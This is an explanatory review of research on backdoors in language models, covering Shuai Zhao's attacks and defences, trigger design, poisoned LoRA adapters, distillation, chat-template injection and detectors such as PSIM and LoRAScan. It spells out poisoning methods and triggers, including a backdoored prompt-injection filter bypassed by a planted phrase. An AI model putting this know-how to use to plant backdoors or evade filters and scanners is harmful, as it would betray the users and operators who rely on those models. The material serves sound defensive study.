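# What Shuai Zhao's backdoor research implies for trusting fine-tuned and third-party language models

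## What a backdoor is, and what users of other people's models take on trust

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger, which is a word, sentence, sentence structure or prompt that an attacker chose in advance. On all other inputs the model works as its user expects. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, credit Gu and colleagues with bringing the idea into deep learning in 2017 and compare the danger to running untrusted software found online. A language model is harder to inspect than software, however, because an analyst can read a program's instructions, but nobody can yet work out everything a model will do from the millions or billions of numbers it consists of.

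Shuai Zhao builds both backdoors and defences against them. He received his PhD from Jinan University in China in 2024 and is a postdoctoral researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. His adviser, Luu Anh Tuan, is an associate professor of computing and a co-author of all six studies discussed below. *A Survey of Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) attributes the risk to users' limited computing power. Users who can't train a large model themselves download an open one or hand the whole training process to a third party, and either way someone else controls the training. The journal version, *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025), calls for more research on attacks that need no training.

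### The parts of an attack

A classifier might read a sentence from a film review and answer "positive" or "negative". An attacker who wants to hide praise for a film could make it answer "negative" whenever the review contains the sentence "I watched this 3D movie", a trigger that several of Zhao's papers use. A trigger can also be meaningless. When Kurita and colleagues added the non-word "cf" to a review that called a film lifeless, their poisoned model's confidence that the review was positive rose from 0.10% to 100%. The same attack works on a spam or toxicity filter, where the attacker wants the answer "not spam" or "not toxic".

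Researchers describe such a model with two numbers. Clean accuracy (CA) is its accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which it gives the attacker's chosen output. Papers differ a little over which inputs to count. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced an attack called ICLAttack, use the careful version:

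ASR = (triggered inputs that the model moves to the target label) ÷ (all triggered inputs whose true label is something else)

Without the restriction in the denominator, a flawless clean model would score 50% on a test set where half the reviews were negative and "negative" was the target.

The most direct way to create a backdoor is through the training data. An attacker can add a trigger sentence to admiring reviews and label them "negative", but anyone who reads the data may notice the wrong labels. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by adding the trigger only to reviews that really are negative. Every label is correct, so checking labels doesn't expose the attack, but the model still learns to associate the trigger with "negative". Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Breaking PEFT Limitations* that this method has a weakness, because the trigger carries no information that helps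 with the task and training tends to discard it. ProAttack, which Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2023) present in *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack*, needs no added sentence because it uses the wording of the instruction as the trigger. Some reviews of one class carry one phrasing of the question about sentiment, and all the other reviews carry another.

Few companies would train a review classifier from nothing. They take a general model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. Full fine-tuning updates all of the model's parameters. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) updates or adds only a small number of them, and its most common form is LoRA. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W as it is and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

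W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used in their *P2P* experiments, B and A together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. The result is a LoRA adapter, a small file that people can share separately from the base model.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) affects security because it leaves almost all of the downloaded parameters unchanged. In weight poisoning, the attacker distributes a model whose parameters already contain a backdoor. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that full fine-tuning may overwrite such a backdoor, while PEFT tends to leave it in place. Their defence is called PSIM. Having so few parameters to adjust also makes it harder for an attacker to plant a clean-label backdoor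 through LoRA.

Knowledge distillation is another way for one model's behaviour to pass into a second. A student model trains to imitate a teacher. Where a label says only "negative", a teacher might give 93% negative and 7% positive, and the student learns to reproduce those scores. Sometimes it also learns to match the teacher's internal features, the numbers that the teacher computes just before its answer. *Breaking PEFT Limitations* uses this for an attack called FAKD, and Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, use it for a defence called W2SDefense. In both, the student minimises a sum of the same form:

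loss = α · (error on the labels) + β · (distance from the teacher's outputs) + γ · (distance from the teacher's features)

The Greek letters are weights that the experimenter sets. The main difference is that the teacher has a backdoor in FAKD and is clean in W2SDefense. The student's owner can't tell from the procedure itself which kind of teacher was used.

In-context learning changes no weights. The operator puts a few labelled reviews into the prompt, followed by the new one. The model infers the task from the examples and picks the most likely label. ICLAttack poisons those examples. In one variant, the trigger is in some of the example reviews and must also appear in the user's review. In the other, the format of the prompt is the trigger, so the attack works whatever the user types.

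### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

In the W2SDefense paper, Zhao and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune two copies of LLaMA3, Meta's open model, on SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews. One copy was clean, and they had poisoned the other's weights beforehand, using the rare string "mn" as the trigger. The clean copy reached 95.94% accuracy and the poisoned copy 96.05%, a difference of two sentences on SST-2's usual test set of 1,821. But when the input contained "mn", the poisoned model gave the attacker's label 99.78% of the time.

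The other two models in the experiment lost a little accuracy when poisoned. Vicuna fell from 96.49% to 95.72% and Qwen2.5 from 96.27% to 96.10%. A tester with both versions of Vicuna might find the drop suspicious, but someone who downloads a model has no clean version to compare it with, and 95.72% is a good score.

A larger test set would not help much, because the backdoor is designed to stay inactive on ordinary test inputs. Trying random triggers would not help much either. A tester could try every word in a 30,000-word vocabulary, but that vocabulary allows about 2 × 10²² five-word sequences, such as "I watched this 3D movie". A trigger may also be a grammatical pattern with no fixed words to find.

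### Why ASR does not start at zero

An ASR of 99.78% needs little interpretation. Lower values do, since a model with no backdoor also gives the attacker's label on some triggered inputs. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, measured how often. They trained BERT, a much smaller and older language model, once on clean data and once on partly poisoned data, and ran both versions on the same triggered test inputs. The SST-2 results were:

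| Trigger | ASR, clean BERT | ASR, poisoned BERT | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 |
| Sentence structure | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 |
| Rewriting in the style of poetry | 79.45% | 93.35% | 13.90 |

Part of the floor is ordinary error, since a clean model misclassifies some reviews whether or not they contain "mn". Shen and colleagues give two further reasons for the high floors in the lower rows. Rewriting a review to fit a pattern can produce text unlike anything in the training data; by their measure, this was true of 21.1% of the poetry-style test inputs. Rewriting can also change a review's meaning so that the attacker's label is correct. They propose replacing the raw ASR with the difference between the two models' ASRs, which they call the attack success rate difference.

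The floor depends on the data and the model as well as on the trigger. For sentence-structure triggers, clean BERT's figure was 25.46% on film reviews but only 6.02% on news articles. Kurita and colleagues found 4.2% for their rare words on SST-2, about half of what Shen and colleagues found for theirs. Researchers therefore have to measure the floor for each experiment, but few of the headline figures in this field come with one. The W2SDefense paper reports an ASR of 17.27% for a sentence-structure trigger in a poisoned LLaMA3 after LoRA training on clean reviews, which is lower than clean BERT's 25.46% for the same type of trigger. LLaMA3's floor may well be different, but it would be rash to conclude from the 17.27% that the backdoor still works on one review in six.

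### What the attacker controls

Whether any of these results applies to a particular user depends mostly on what the attacker had access to, and Zhao's six studies make quite different assumptions about that.

| Study | Type | What the attacker controls | What remains with the user or defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProAttack, 2023 | Attack | Training data: the prompts attached to some examples of one class | The labels, which stay correct |
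| ICLAttack, 2024 | Attack | The deployed prompt, including its examples and format | The text of the query |
| PSIM, 2024 | Defence | Released weights, poisoned with knowledge of the user's training data or of the task alone | Clean training data, further fine-tuning and screening of inputs |
| FAKD, 2024–25 | Attack | The whole training run, both data and process | The choice of whom to hire |
| W2SDefense, 2024–25 | Defence | Released weights | Clean training data, access to the weights and a small clean model |
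| P2P, 2025 | Defence | Training data: a third-party dataset or outsourced labelling | The fine-tuning run and the freedom to edit the data first |

FAKD makes the assumption most generous to the attacker, who runs everything because the victim lacks the computing power. The result therefore has little bearing on a company that trains in-house on its own data. PSIM's attacker may know much less. In the case that Zhao and colleagues call more realistic, the attacker knows only that the victim will classify film reviews, and poisons the model with reviews from IMDB instead of the victim's own collection. Anyone who publishes a model for a common task could do the same.

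None of the six assumes an attacker who merely publishes an adapter, although FAKD's hired trainer could deliver its work in that form.

The defences PSIM and W2SDefense both assume that the user has clean, labelled data for the task, which is reasonable for film reviews but less so for a general assistant. W2SDefense also needs a teacher model free of backdoors. Zhao and colleagues assume that the defender can download a clean BERT or GPT-2 from the official repository, so the user has to trust one downloaded model to protect against backdoors in another.

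### What a hash or a signature proves

Users have good tools for checking claims about a model's origin, such as "from the official repository." A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. Changing one weight in the model produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that yields the same one. If the publisher posts the hash of its model, a user can compute the hash of the downloaded copy and compare the two. A match shows integrity, meaning that the copy is bit for bit the file the publisher hashed, provided the posted hash came from a page the attacker could not edit.

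A digital signature adds evidence of origin. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check succeeds only if someone who holds the private key signed that exact file. The user still has to know that the key belongs to the publisher and that nobody has stolen it.

Kurita and colleagues describe two ways poisoned weights could reach users, and checking hashes and signatures stops only one of them. An attacker might pretend to host a mirror of a well-known model, but the hash wouldn't match, so the user would find out. The attacker might instead publish a specialised model, such as one tuned for film reviews, under their own name. The hash then matches and the signature is genuine, because the attacker is the publisher. Neither check examines the training data or the model's behaviour.

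Besides helping to catch fake mirrors, hashes let users confirm that they are running the same model an auditor examined, if the auditor publishes the file's hash. The audit's assurance covers only that file. A LoRA adapter added to the model needs its own check, and checking the hash of the weights won't detect an attack like ICLAttack, which works through the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

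An honest publisher can also unknowingly sign a poisoned model, for instance after buying labelled reviews from a careless or malicious supplier. The publisher could also sign a record of the training data and code. The remaining questions would be whether the record is truthful and whether the listed data were clean, and clean-label poisoning is hard to detect by reading the data.

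## How a backdoor arrives: checkpoints, adapters, distillation and prompts

### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. An attacker who poisons one usually can't see the data the user will fine-tune it on, so the attacker plants the backdoor using a proxy dataset. This is a public dataset for the same kind of task, such as the IMDB reviews in the PSIM experiments.

Kurita and colleagues designed a training loss for this situation:

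loss = L_P + λ · max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

L_P is the model's error on the poisoned examples. L_FT is its error on the user's task, which the attacker estimates from the proxy data. Each gradient (∇) points in the direction in which that error grows fastest. If the product of the two gradients is negative, the user's fine-tuning would tend to undo the backdoor, so the second term adds a penalty, scaled by λ. Kurita and colleagues also replaced the trigger word's vector, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, with the average vector for words typical of the target class. When Zhao and colleagues compared ProAttack with earlier attacks on BERT, they listed an ASR of 100% for Kurita's method on SST-2.

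An attacker can also edit the weights directly, without a training run. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security altered the open model GPT-J so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, under a misspelling of the original publisher's name. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a range of attacks under one protocol and found that weight-editing attacks that succeed on earlier models are less effective on modern open ones. Success also did not rise or fall steadily with model size, so a result on one model is weak evidence about another.

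Press reports of "backdoored models" usually concern malicious code in the model file rather than a backdoor in the model's behaviour. Some models come in Python's pickle format, which can run code as soon as the user loads the file. The security company JFrog reported in 2024 that it had found about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an outsider remote control of the user's computer. The safetensors format prevents this by storing only numbers, but it doesn't stop a behavioural backdoor, which is contained in those numbers. The behavioural attacks in the rest of this section are all researchers' experiments.

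### Adapters

Zhao's own work reports two very different results on how easily LoRA training picks up a backdoor. In a pilot study for FAKD, Zhao and colleagues put the trigger "mn" into 1,000 of the 6,920 training reviews in SST-2, all of them truly negative, and trained OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta. This kind of rare-word attack is called BadNet. Full fine-tuning gave an ASR of 99.23%, and LoRA gave 15.51%. With 1,500 poisoned reviews, the ASR for LoRA rose only to 54.57%.

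The trigger mattered a good deal. LoRA reached 78.22% with the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" as the trigger, and 81.08% with a sentence structure as the trigger and only 300 poisoned reviews. The pilot has no clean model for comparison, so some of the 15.51% may be ordinary error.

In the P2P experiments, by contrast, the same rare-word attack worked with LoRA, succeeding 99.78% of the time on Qwen-3-8B and 100% on LLaMA-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues poisoned 2% of the training data, about 138 reviews for SST-2, which was far fewer than the less successful attack used.

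A third experiment helps explain the gap and also tests a case that none of Zhao's six studies covers, in which an attacker simply publishes an adapter. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters that turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter for prompt injections, inputs meant to override an application's instructions. The poisoned examples were malicious prompts that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standards document, and were falsely labeled "benign". An attacker who knew the phrase could then get past the filter.

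| Setting | FAKD pilot | P2P | Lelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | OPT-1.3B | Qwen-3-8B, LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
| Poisoned examples | 1,000 of 6,920 | 2% | 25, added to 546 clean ones |
| Labels of poisoned examples | Correct | Not stated | False |
| LoRA rank | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| ASR | 15.51% | 99.78% and 100% | 100% |

Model size can't be the main explanation, since the P2P attack also reached 97.81% on a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. Labels probably account for part of the gap. When Zhao and colleagues switched to false labels in the FAKD setting, LoRA's ASR on SST-2 rose to 60.84%, well short of the 100% they got from full fine-tuning. The P2P paper doesn't state plainly whether its attacks used false labels, but it describes choosing examples at random and aligning them with the target label, which suggests that they did.

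The attack success rate also depends on rank. With 25 poisoned examples, Lelle measured an average rate of 52.8% at rank 8, the rank used in the FAKD pilot, and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Clean accuracy barely changed.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, may matter as much. LoRA generally needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, but the FAKD experiments set it ten times lower than the other two studies did. The answer format also differed, since P2P has the model write its label as a word after a prompt, whereas FAKD appears to train a separate classification layer. Nobody has varied these settings one at a time between the two experiments, so their separate effects are unknown.

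The pilot's 15.51% is little reassurance to users, because it comes from one combination of settings, and someone who trains an adapter to poison it can choose others. Even a user who trains in-house on a bought dataset is likely to pick settings closer to those of P2P, because they are common for LoRA.

Lelle also measured how few poisoned examples are enough to backdoor an adapter. With 10, the ASR was 1.7%, the same as for an adapter with none. Between 18 and 22, the result depended heavily on which prompts were randomly drawn. At 23 examples, equal to 4.2% of the clean training set, the average ASR reached 91.7% and varied little between runs. Clean accuracy stayed between about 94% and 97% throughout. The larger, 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 needed less poison. Five examples gave an ASR of 58%, and 15 were enough for a reliable backdoor. These thresholds come from one small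 dataset with only 60 malicious test prompts, so they are better treated as rough estimates than as safe limits.

An adapter may also learn a broader trigger than the one the attacker planted. The most heavily poisoned Qwen adapter let through 96% of malicious prompts that cited other RFC documents, but only 17% of those that cited other authorities, such as ISO standards, in the same format. On Llama 3.2 1B, the active part of the trigger was the word "per" at the start of the prompt, so an ordinary user could set off the backdoor by accident.

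Users often merge an adapter into its base model. Merging a single adapter only computes W + BA in advance, so apart from rounding, the merged model behaves exactly like the base model with the adapter loaded, including any backdoor. But the merged model looks like an ordinary checkpoint, and a later user can't tell which adapters went into it unless the publisher keeps a record.

The effect of merging several adapters is harder to predict. With two adapters, the weights become W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, often with a scaling factor on each term, and the second adapter may weaken a backdoor in the first or leave it intact. Li and colleagues list surviving a merge among attackers' goals. There is no reason to assume that a clean adapter will cancel out a poisoned one unless that particular combination has been tested.

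### Distillation

Zhao and colleagues developed FAKD to overcome the weakness they found in their pilot. They first poison BERT, which is small enough to fine-tune fully with little compute, until its attack success rate (ASR) exceeds 95%. BERT then serves as the teacher while a much larger student trains with LoRA on poisoned data. Across OPT, LLaMA, Vicuna and Mistral, FAKD raised BadNet's average ASR on SST-2 from 35.91% to 94.39%, while average clean accuracy fell from 96.07% to 95.21%.

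A weak teacher can help this much because the student copies a signal about the trigger, "mn", that the labels lack. Training on correct labels does little to make the student rely on "mn", but the poisoned teacher relies on it heavily. The teacher's raw scores and internal features can differ between a plain negative review and one with the trigger, even when its answer doesn't. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the results from removing parts of the loss reasonably well. For OPT on SST-2, training on labels alone gave an attack success rate of 15.73%. Adding the teacher's scores raised it to 72.28%, and adding its features as well raised it to 94.94%. Adding the features without the scores gave 14.08%, no better than labels alone.

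In FAKD the attacker runs the whole process and includes triggered reviews throughout the student's training. The experiment therefore shows that a dishonest contractor can use distillation to plant a backdoor, but not that a backdoor passes to the student when an innocent user distils a downloaded teacher on clean data.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*, tested that second case with an attack called ATBA. The attacker publishes a poisoned teacher, and the user distils it into a smaller model using only clean examples. Ordinary triggers mostly failed. On a set of product reviews, their ASR dropped from 100% in the teacher to below 20% in the student. ATBA searches for triggers that are likely to survive distillation. It starts with words that occur only in training texts of the target class and removes those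 too obviously tied to that class. The attacker then simulates the user's distillation with a stand-in student and keeps the words that work best there. In the real students, which ranged from 12 million to 2.7 billion parameters, the ASR was between 60% and 99.8%.

Much of this may come from the choice of trigger words rather than from a transferred backdoor. For the product reviews, the search selected "bonus" and "faster", and the attack was meant to make negative reviews come out as positive. Words like these might push any sentiment classifier towards "positive". Cheng and colleagues observe that the triggers stay active even when the teacher is clean. As they increased the teacher's influence on one student, its ASR rose from about 50% to 90%, while students trained without the teacher reached no more than about 50%. On those figures, the teacher contributes about 40 points and the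 choice of words contributes the rest.

The attack also assumes that the user distils on the same dataset the attacker used, into a model of the same general architecture. Using the same dataset is plausible if it is a popular benchmark, but much less so if it is a company's private data.

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that one model can pass a trait to another through training data that doesn't mention it, an effect called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they gave a teacher model a fondness for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then filtered the sequences and fine-tuned a student model on them, which made the student much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model or a closely matched one. The researchers also proved a limited version of this mathematically.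 If the two models share their starting weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

The traits in those experiments showed up in general behaviour without a trigger, so the work doesn't establish that a backdoor would transfer the same way. It does suggest that finding nothing suspicious in a teacher's outputs is less reassuring than it seems, especially if the student and teacher come from the same model family. Distilling into an unrelated base model avoids the condition under which the effect appeared, though it would not stop ATBA, which uses carefully chosen trigger words.

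### Prompts and chat templates

ProAttack works only if the operator prompts the deployed model with the attacker's wording of the instruction, which could happen if a poisoned dataset came with a recommended prompt. With BERT-base on SST-2, Zhao and colleagues reached an attack success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 91.68%, compared with 91.61% for a clean model trained with prompts.

Other results are less uniform. When the same paper trains models on only 16 examples per class, the attack often lowers accuracy. A large version of BERT falls from 88.08% to 81.11% on SST-2, a drop that a careful user might notice. According to the paper's text, six poisoned examples give GPT-Neo an ASR above 95% on datasets including MR, another set of film reviews. But its table lists 63.79% for MR with six examples, 57.97% with eight and 83.49% with ten. Results varied even more in later tests by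 Zhao's group. Under LoRA, ProAttack reached an ASR of 37.84% on OPT in the FAKD experiments and 100% on Qwen-3 in P2P. The 100% on BERT shows that wording can act as a trigger, but it doesn't reliably predict how often the attack would work on another model.

ICLAttack poisons only the deployed prompt. Zhao and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 95.0% on OPT models across three datasets. On Falcon-180B, the largest model they tested, the success rate on SST-2 was 86.58% with poisoned examples and 80.76% with a poisoned prompt format.

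The OPT average should be interpreted with care because one of its three datasets, OLID, provides very little evidence about the attack. OLID is a collection of offensive and inoffensive tweets, and the attack repeatedly reached an ASR of 100% on it. The published percentages fit a test set of 858 tweets, of which 239 had a true label other than the target. Even without an attack, a model that gave every tweet the target label would get 619 right, for an accuracy of 72.14% and an ASR of 100%. The smallest OPT model's accuracy without the attack was also 72.14%, and the other four sizes in the comparison scored only 0.7 to 4.6 points higher.

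The SST-2 results show more clearly that poisoned prompts change these models' answers. Without the attack, the five OPT models averaged 91.30% accuracy. Even if all their mistakes had favoured the attacker's label, they would have given it to only about 17% of the reviews whose correct label was the other one. With the attack, they gave it to an average of 94.25% of those reviews when the examples were poisoned and 96.03% when the prompt format was poisoned.

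However, the version with poisoned examples depends heavily on where the trigger appears. On OPT-6.7B, its success rate was 99.78% with the trigger at the end of each text, 36.19% at the beginning and 19.80% at random positions. The models tested (OPT, GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, MPT and Falcon) also all date from 2023 or earlier, and today's models handle instructions and examples quite differently, so users can't predict from the ICLAttack figures how a current model would respond.

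More recent attacks use instructions in the chat template instead of examples. A chat template is a short program, usually shipped with the model's tokenizer (the component that splits text into units the model can process). It combines the user's messages and the operator's instructions into the single text the model receives. Most users never open it. *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that whoever controls the template can add a hidden instruction to the system prompt, which models are trained to prioritize. The instruction tells the model to give the attacker's label whenever the trigger appears.

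The attack needs no poisoned data or retraining. It reached an attack success rate of up to 100% across six open and three closed models, and single-word triggers generally worked better than whole sentences. Hugging Face's automatic checks did not flag the altered files. When Wang and colleagues asked another language model to review the templates, it caught only a small fraction.

The results for open models are more worrying, because a user who downloads one normally runs the template that comes with it. The company behind a closed model usually applies its own template on its own servers, so an attacker would need another way into the system prompt, such as a third-party application built on the model. A better model isn't obviously safer, since the attack relies on the model following its system prompt. Hashing the weights won't reveal a changed template, so the user also has to check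 the tokenizer files.

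## Detecting backdoors in models, adapters and inputs

Someone who has downloaded a model can check it for a backdoor before using it, or check each input for a trigger as it comes in. Checking the model is harder, because a clean result has to hold for every future input. Checking inputs lets the user work with a model that may have a backdoor, but it adds a step to every query and rejects some harmless inputs. PSIM, the only detector among Zhao's three defences, checks inputs.

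### Screening a classifier's inputs with PSIM

A poisoned classifier is usually almost certain of its answer when it sees the trigger. PSIM, the Poisoned Sample Identification Module, uses that certainty to catch triggered inputs. Zhao and colleagues build and run it in four steps:

1. Make a second copy of the suspect model.
2. Take clean examples of the task, such as film reviews, and give each one a random label.
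3. Train the copy on these examples with PEFT. Separately, train the working model on the correct labels.
4. Send each new input to the copy first. If the copy's confidence in any label exceeds a threshold, reject the input. Otherwise, let the working model answer.

Random labels make the copy unsure about ordinary reviews. If it gives "negative" a probability p, and half the random labels are negative, its expected loss is

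loss = −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

This is smallest at p = ½, so training pushes the copy towards 50% confidence. The clean reviews don't contain the trigger, so training does little to break the trigger's link with the attacker's label, and a review containing "mn" still gets a high score. Zhao and colleagues tried five thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8 and found that 0.7 worked best overall.

Their results for LLaMA, fine-tuned with LoRA on SST-2, were:

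| Trigger | Attacker's knowledge | ASR without PSIM | ASR with PSIM | CA without PSIM | CA with PSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | Task only | 100% | 0% | 95.94% | 94.78% |
| Fixed sentence | Task only | 100% | 0% | 96.10% | 94.51% |
| Sentence structure | Task only | 70.85% | 29.04% | 95.61% | 94.07% |
| Rare word | Training data | 100% | 0% | 94.38% | 94.12% |
| Fixed sentence | Training data | 100% | 1.10% | 95.28% | 95.28% |
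| Sentence structure | Training data | 98.57% | 55.34% | 96.43% | 91.54% |

The result for fixed-sentence triggers is an advance on ONION, an older defence that deletes words that make a text less fluent. ONION cut the attack success rate to about 22% for the rare-word trigger but left it above 93% for the fixed-sentence trigger.

PSIM does much worse when the trigger is a sentence structure, probably because the same structure occurs in some clean reviews, so the random labels weaken the structure's link with the attacker's label in the copy. When the attacker knew only the task, the remaining 29.04% was close to the 25.46% that Shen and colleagues measured for a clean BERT, so much of it could be ordinary error, but that is a less plausible explanation for the 55.34%.

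The attacker's knowledge of the training data doesn't fully account for the failure either. On a set of product reviews the order reversed, and LLaMA's attack success rate stayed at 59.46% when the attacker knew only the task but fell to 12.27% when the attacker knew the data. RoBERTa, a smaller model, got down to 3.30% on SST-2 even against an attacker who knew the data. It would be hard for a user to predict which result they would get.

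The copy needs clean text from the task, though the labels don't have to be correct. If the examples included triggered reviews, training on random labels would also lower the copy's confidence on triggered inputs, and PSIM would miss them. PSIM also needs a fixed set of labels to randomise and score. An assistant that writes free text has no such set, and it often assigns the next word a high probability for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. In the P2P paper, Zhao and colleagues describe PSIM as "tailored exclusively for text classification".

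PSIM reduces a clean model's accuracy only slightly, by 0.14 to 1.08 points for BERT, depending on the fine-tuning method. The threshold is a bigger worry, because Zhao and colleagues set it by hand while testing against backdoors they had planted themselves. A user who doesn't know the trigger can measure how many clean inputs a threshold rejects, but not how many triggered inputs it misses.

### Detecting poisoned LoRA adapters

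In 2026, researchers tested several ways to detect poisoned adapters. LoRAScan monitors an adapter's internal activity as it processes each prompt, while spectral detection and behavioural probing classify the whole adapter as poisoned or clean.

| Method | Test set | Caught | False alarms | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRAScan | 12,475 triggered and 12,475 clean inputs to 75 poisoned adapters | 98.49% of triggered inputs | 3.41% of clean inputs | Trusted base model, separate adapter, access to internal activity, 40 clean prompts |
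| Spectral detection | 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for each of three model families | 100% of poisoned adapters | 0% | Known clean and poisoned adapters for the same base model, and an attacker who isn't trying to evade the detector |
| Behavioural probing | 34 adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 100% if the probes share words with the trigger, otherwise 83–87% | 0% | Known task, and probes that resemble the trigger |

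LoRAScan relies on the shape of LoRA's calculation. At each place where the adapter attaches to the model, the matrix A compresses the model's activity into a few numbers, and B expands them again. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, found that a trigger tends to make the compressed numbers jump at a few words of the prompt. They score each attachment point as

s = M · log(1 + M / m)

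where M is the largest activity at any word and m is the average over all words. The score is high when the peak is both large and isolated. LoRAScan runs 40 ordinary prompts, keeps the 5% of attachment points whose scores vary least, and rejects any later prompt whose average score at those points is unusually high. This selection matters a good deal. When Obidov and colleagues monitored every attachment point, they caught only 81.24% of triggered inputs.

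The threshold was set to reject about 0.1% of clean prompts if the scores followed a normal distribution. It actually rejected 3.41% on average, and 7.3% for Llama-2 on one task. At the average rate, a service that handled 10,000 clean prompts a day would turn away 341.

LoRAScan can't run directly on a merged model because it no longer has a separate A matrix. The attacks came from an existing benchmark, so they weren't designed to evade LoRAScan. Obidov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might train an adapter to smooth out its spikes.

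A site that hosts thousands of adapters needs a verdict on each one, preferably without running it. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, examine the weight change BA in four matrices of a single layer. At rank 16, the change acts along up to 16 independent directions, and a singular value, σ, gives its strength along each. One of their statistics is the share of the strongest direction:

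share = σ₁ ÷ (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ₁₆)

If all 16 directions were equally strong, the share would be 6.25%. A simple rule, such as writing "HACKED" whenever "cf" appears, tends to concentrate the change in fewer directions, which raises the share. The detector combines 20 statistics of this general kind, using weights learned from 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters.

The poisoned test adapters used the same two triggers as the ones the detector was trained on, so the perfect score shows only that the detector can recognise new adapters with those triggers.

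Lelle found a different weight statistic that also separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. On the 7-billion-parameter version, its AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.65. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. A threshold set on rank-16 adapters caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. A scanner could read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and keep a threshold for each rank, but it would also need new reference adapters for each base model.

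*Z-PEFT* (2026) describes an earlier detector, PEFTGuard, which trains a classifier on the raw adapter weights. A newer attack reduced PEFTGuard's detection rate to zero.

Lelle's behavioural detector runs the adapter instead. It puts various phrases in front of malicious prompts and records how often each phrase makes the adapter answer "benign". It then checks whether any one phrase has an unusually large effect and whether the average across all phrases is high. Lelle chose the threshold on the same 34 adapters used to measure the false-alarm rate, so the reported rate of zero is somewhat optimistic. But the threshold also worked without adjustment on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, and the weight statistic did not.

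Probing works partly because some backdoors, like the RFC backdoor, also activate on inputs other than their exact trigger. When Lelle planted a longer trigger made of common words, phrases from the test's other categories didn't activate it, and the search for a standout phrase failed completely.

### False alarms across a large collection

Even a small false-alarm rate causes trouble when backdoors are rare. Suppose a site hosts 100,000 adapters, 0.1% of which have a backdoor, and a detector catches 98% of the backdoored adapters but wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones.

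| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Clean | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,096 | 97,904 | 100,000 |

Fewer than 5% of the flagged adapters have a backdoor, so it would be unfair to treat a flag as proof against the publisher. A pass is more informative, because it lowers the chance that an adapter has a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 49,000.

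If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, running it on the 2,096 flagged adapters would leave about 96 true alerts and 40 false ones. Two detectors that analyse the same weights would probably make some of the same mistakes, so it makes sense to follow a weight scan with a behavioural test.

Nobody has yet measured these error rates precisely enough for a real site. Finding no false alarms on 50 clean adapters is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate as high as 5.8%, which would mean almost 5,800 false alerts here. The 98% figure also depends on attackers using methods like those in the tests. Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks from another. If attackers could evade the scan entirely, a user would learn almost nothing from a pass.

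### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

A candidate trigger is better evidence than a risk score because the user can test it on the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner that searches open-weight models for candidate triggers. The scanner has the model generate text freely, because the model may reproduce poisoned examples it memorised in training. It then looks for recurring strings and ranks them by their effects on the model's output and on its attention, the mechanism that determines which words influence one another.

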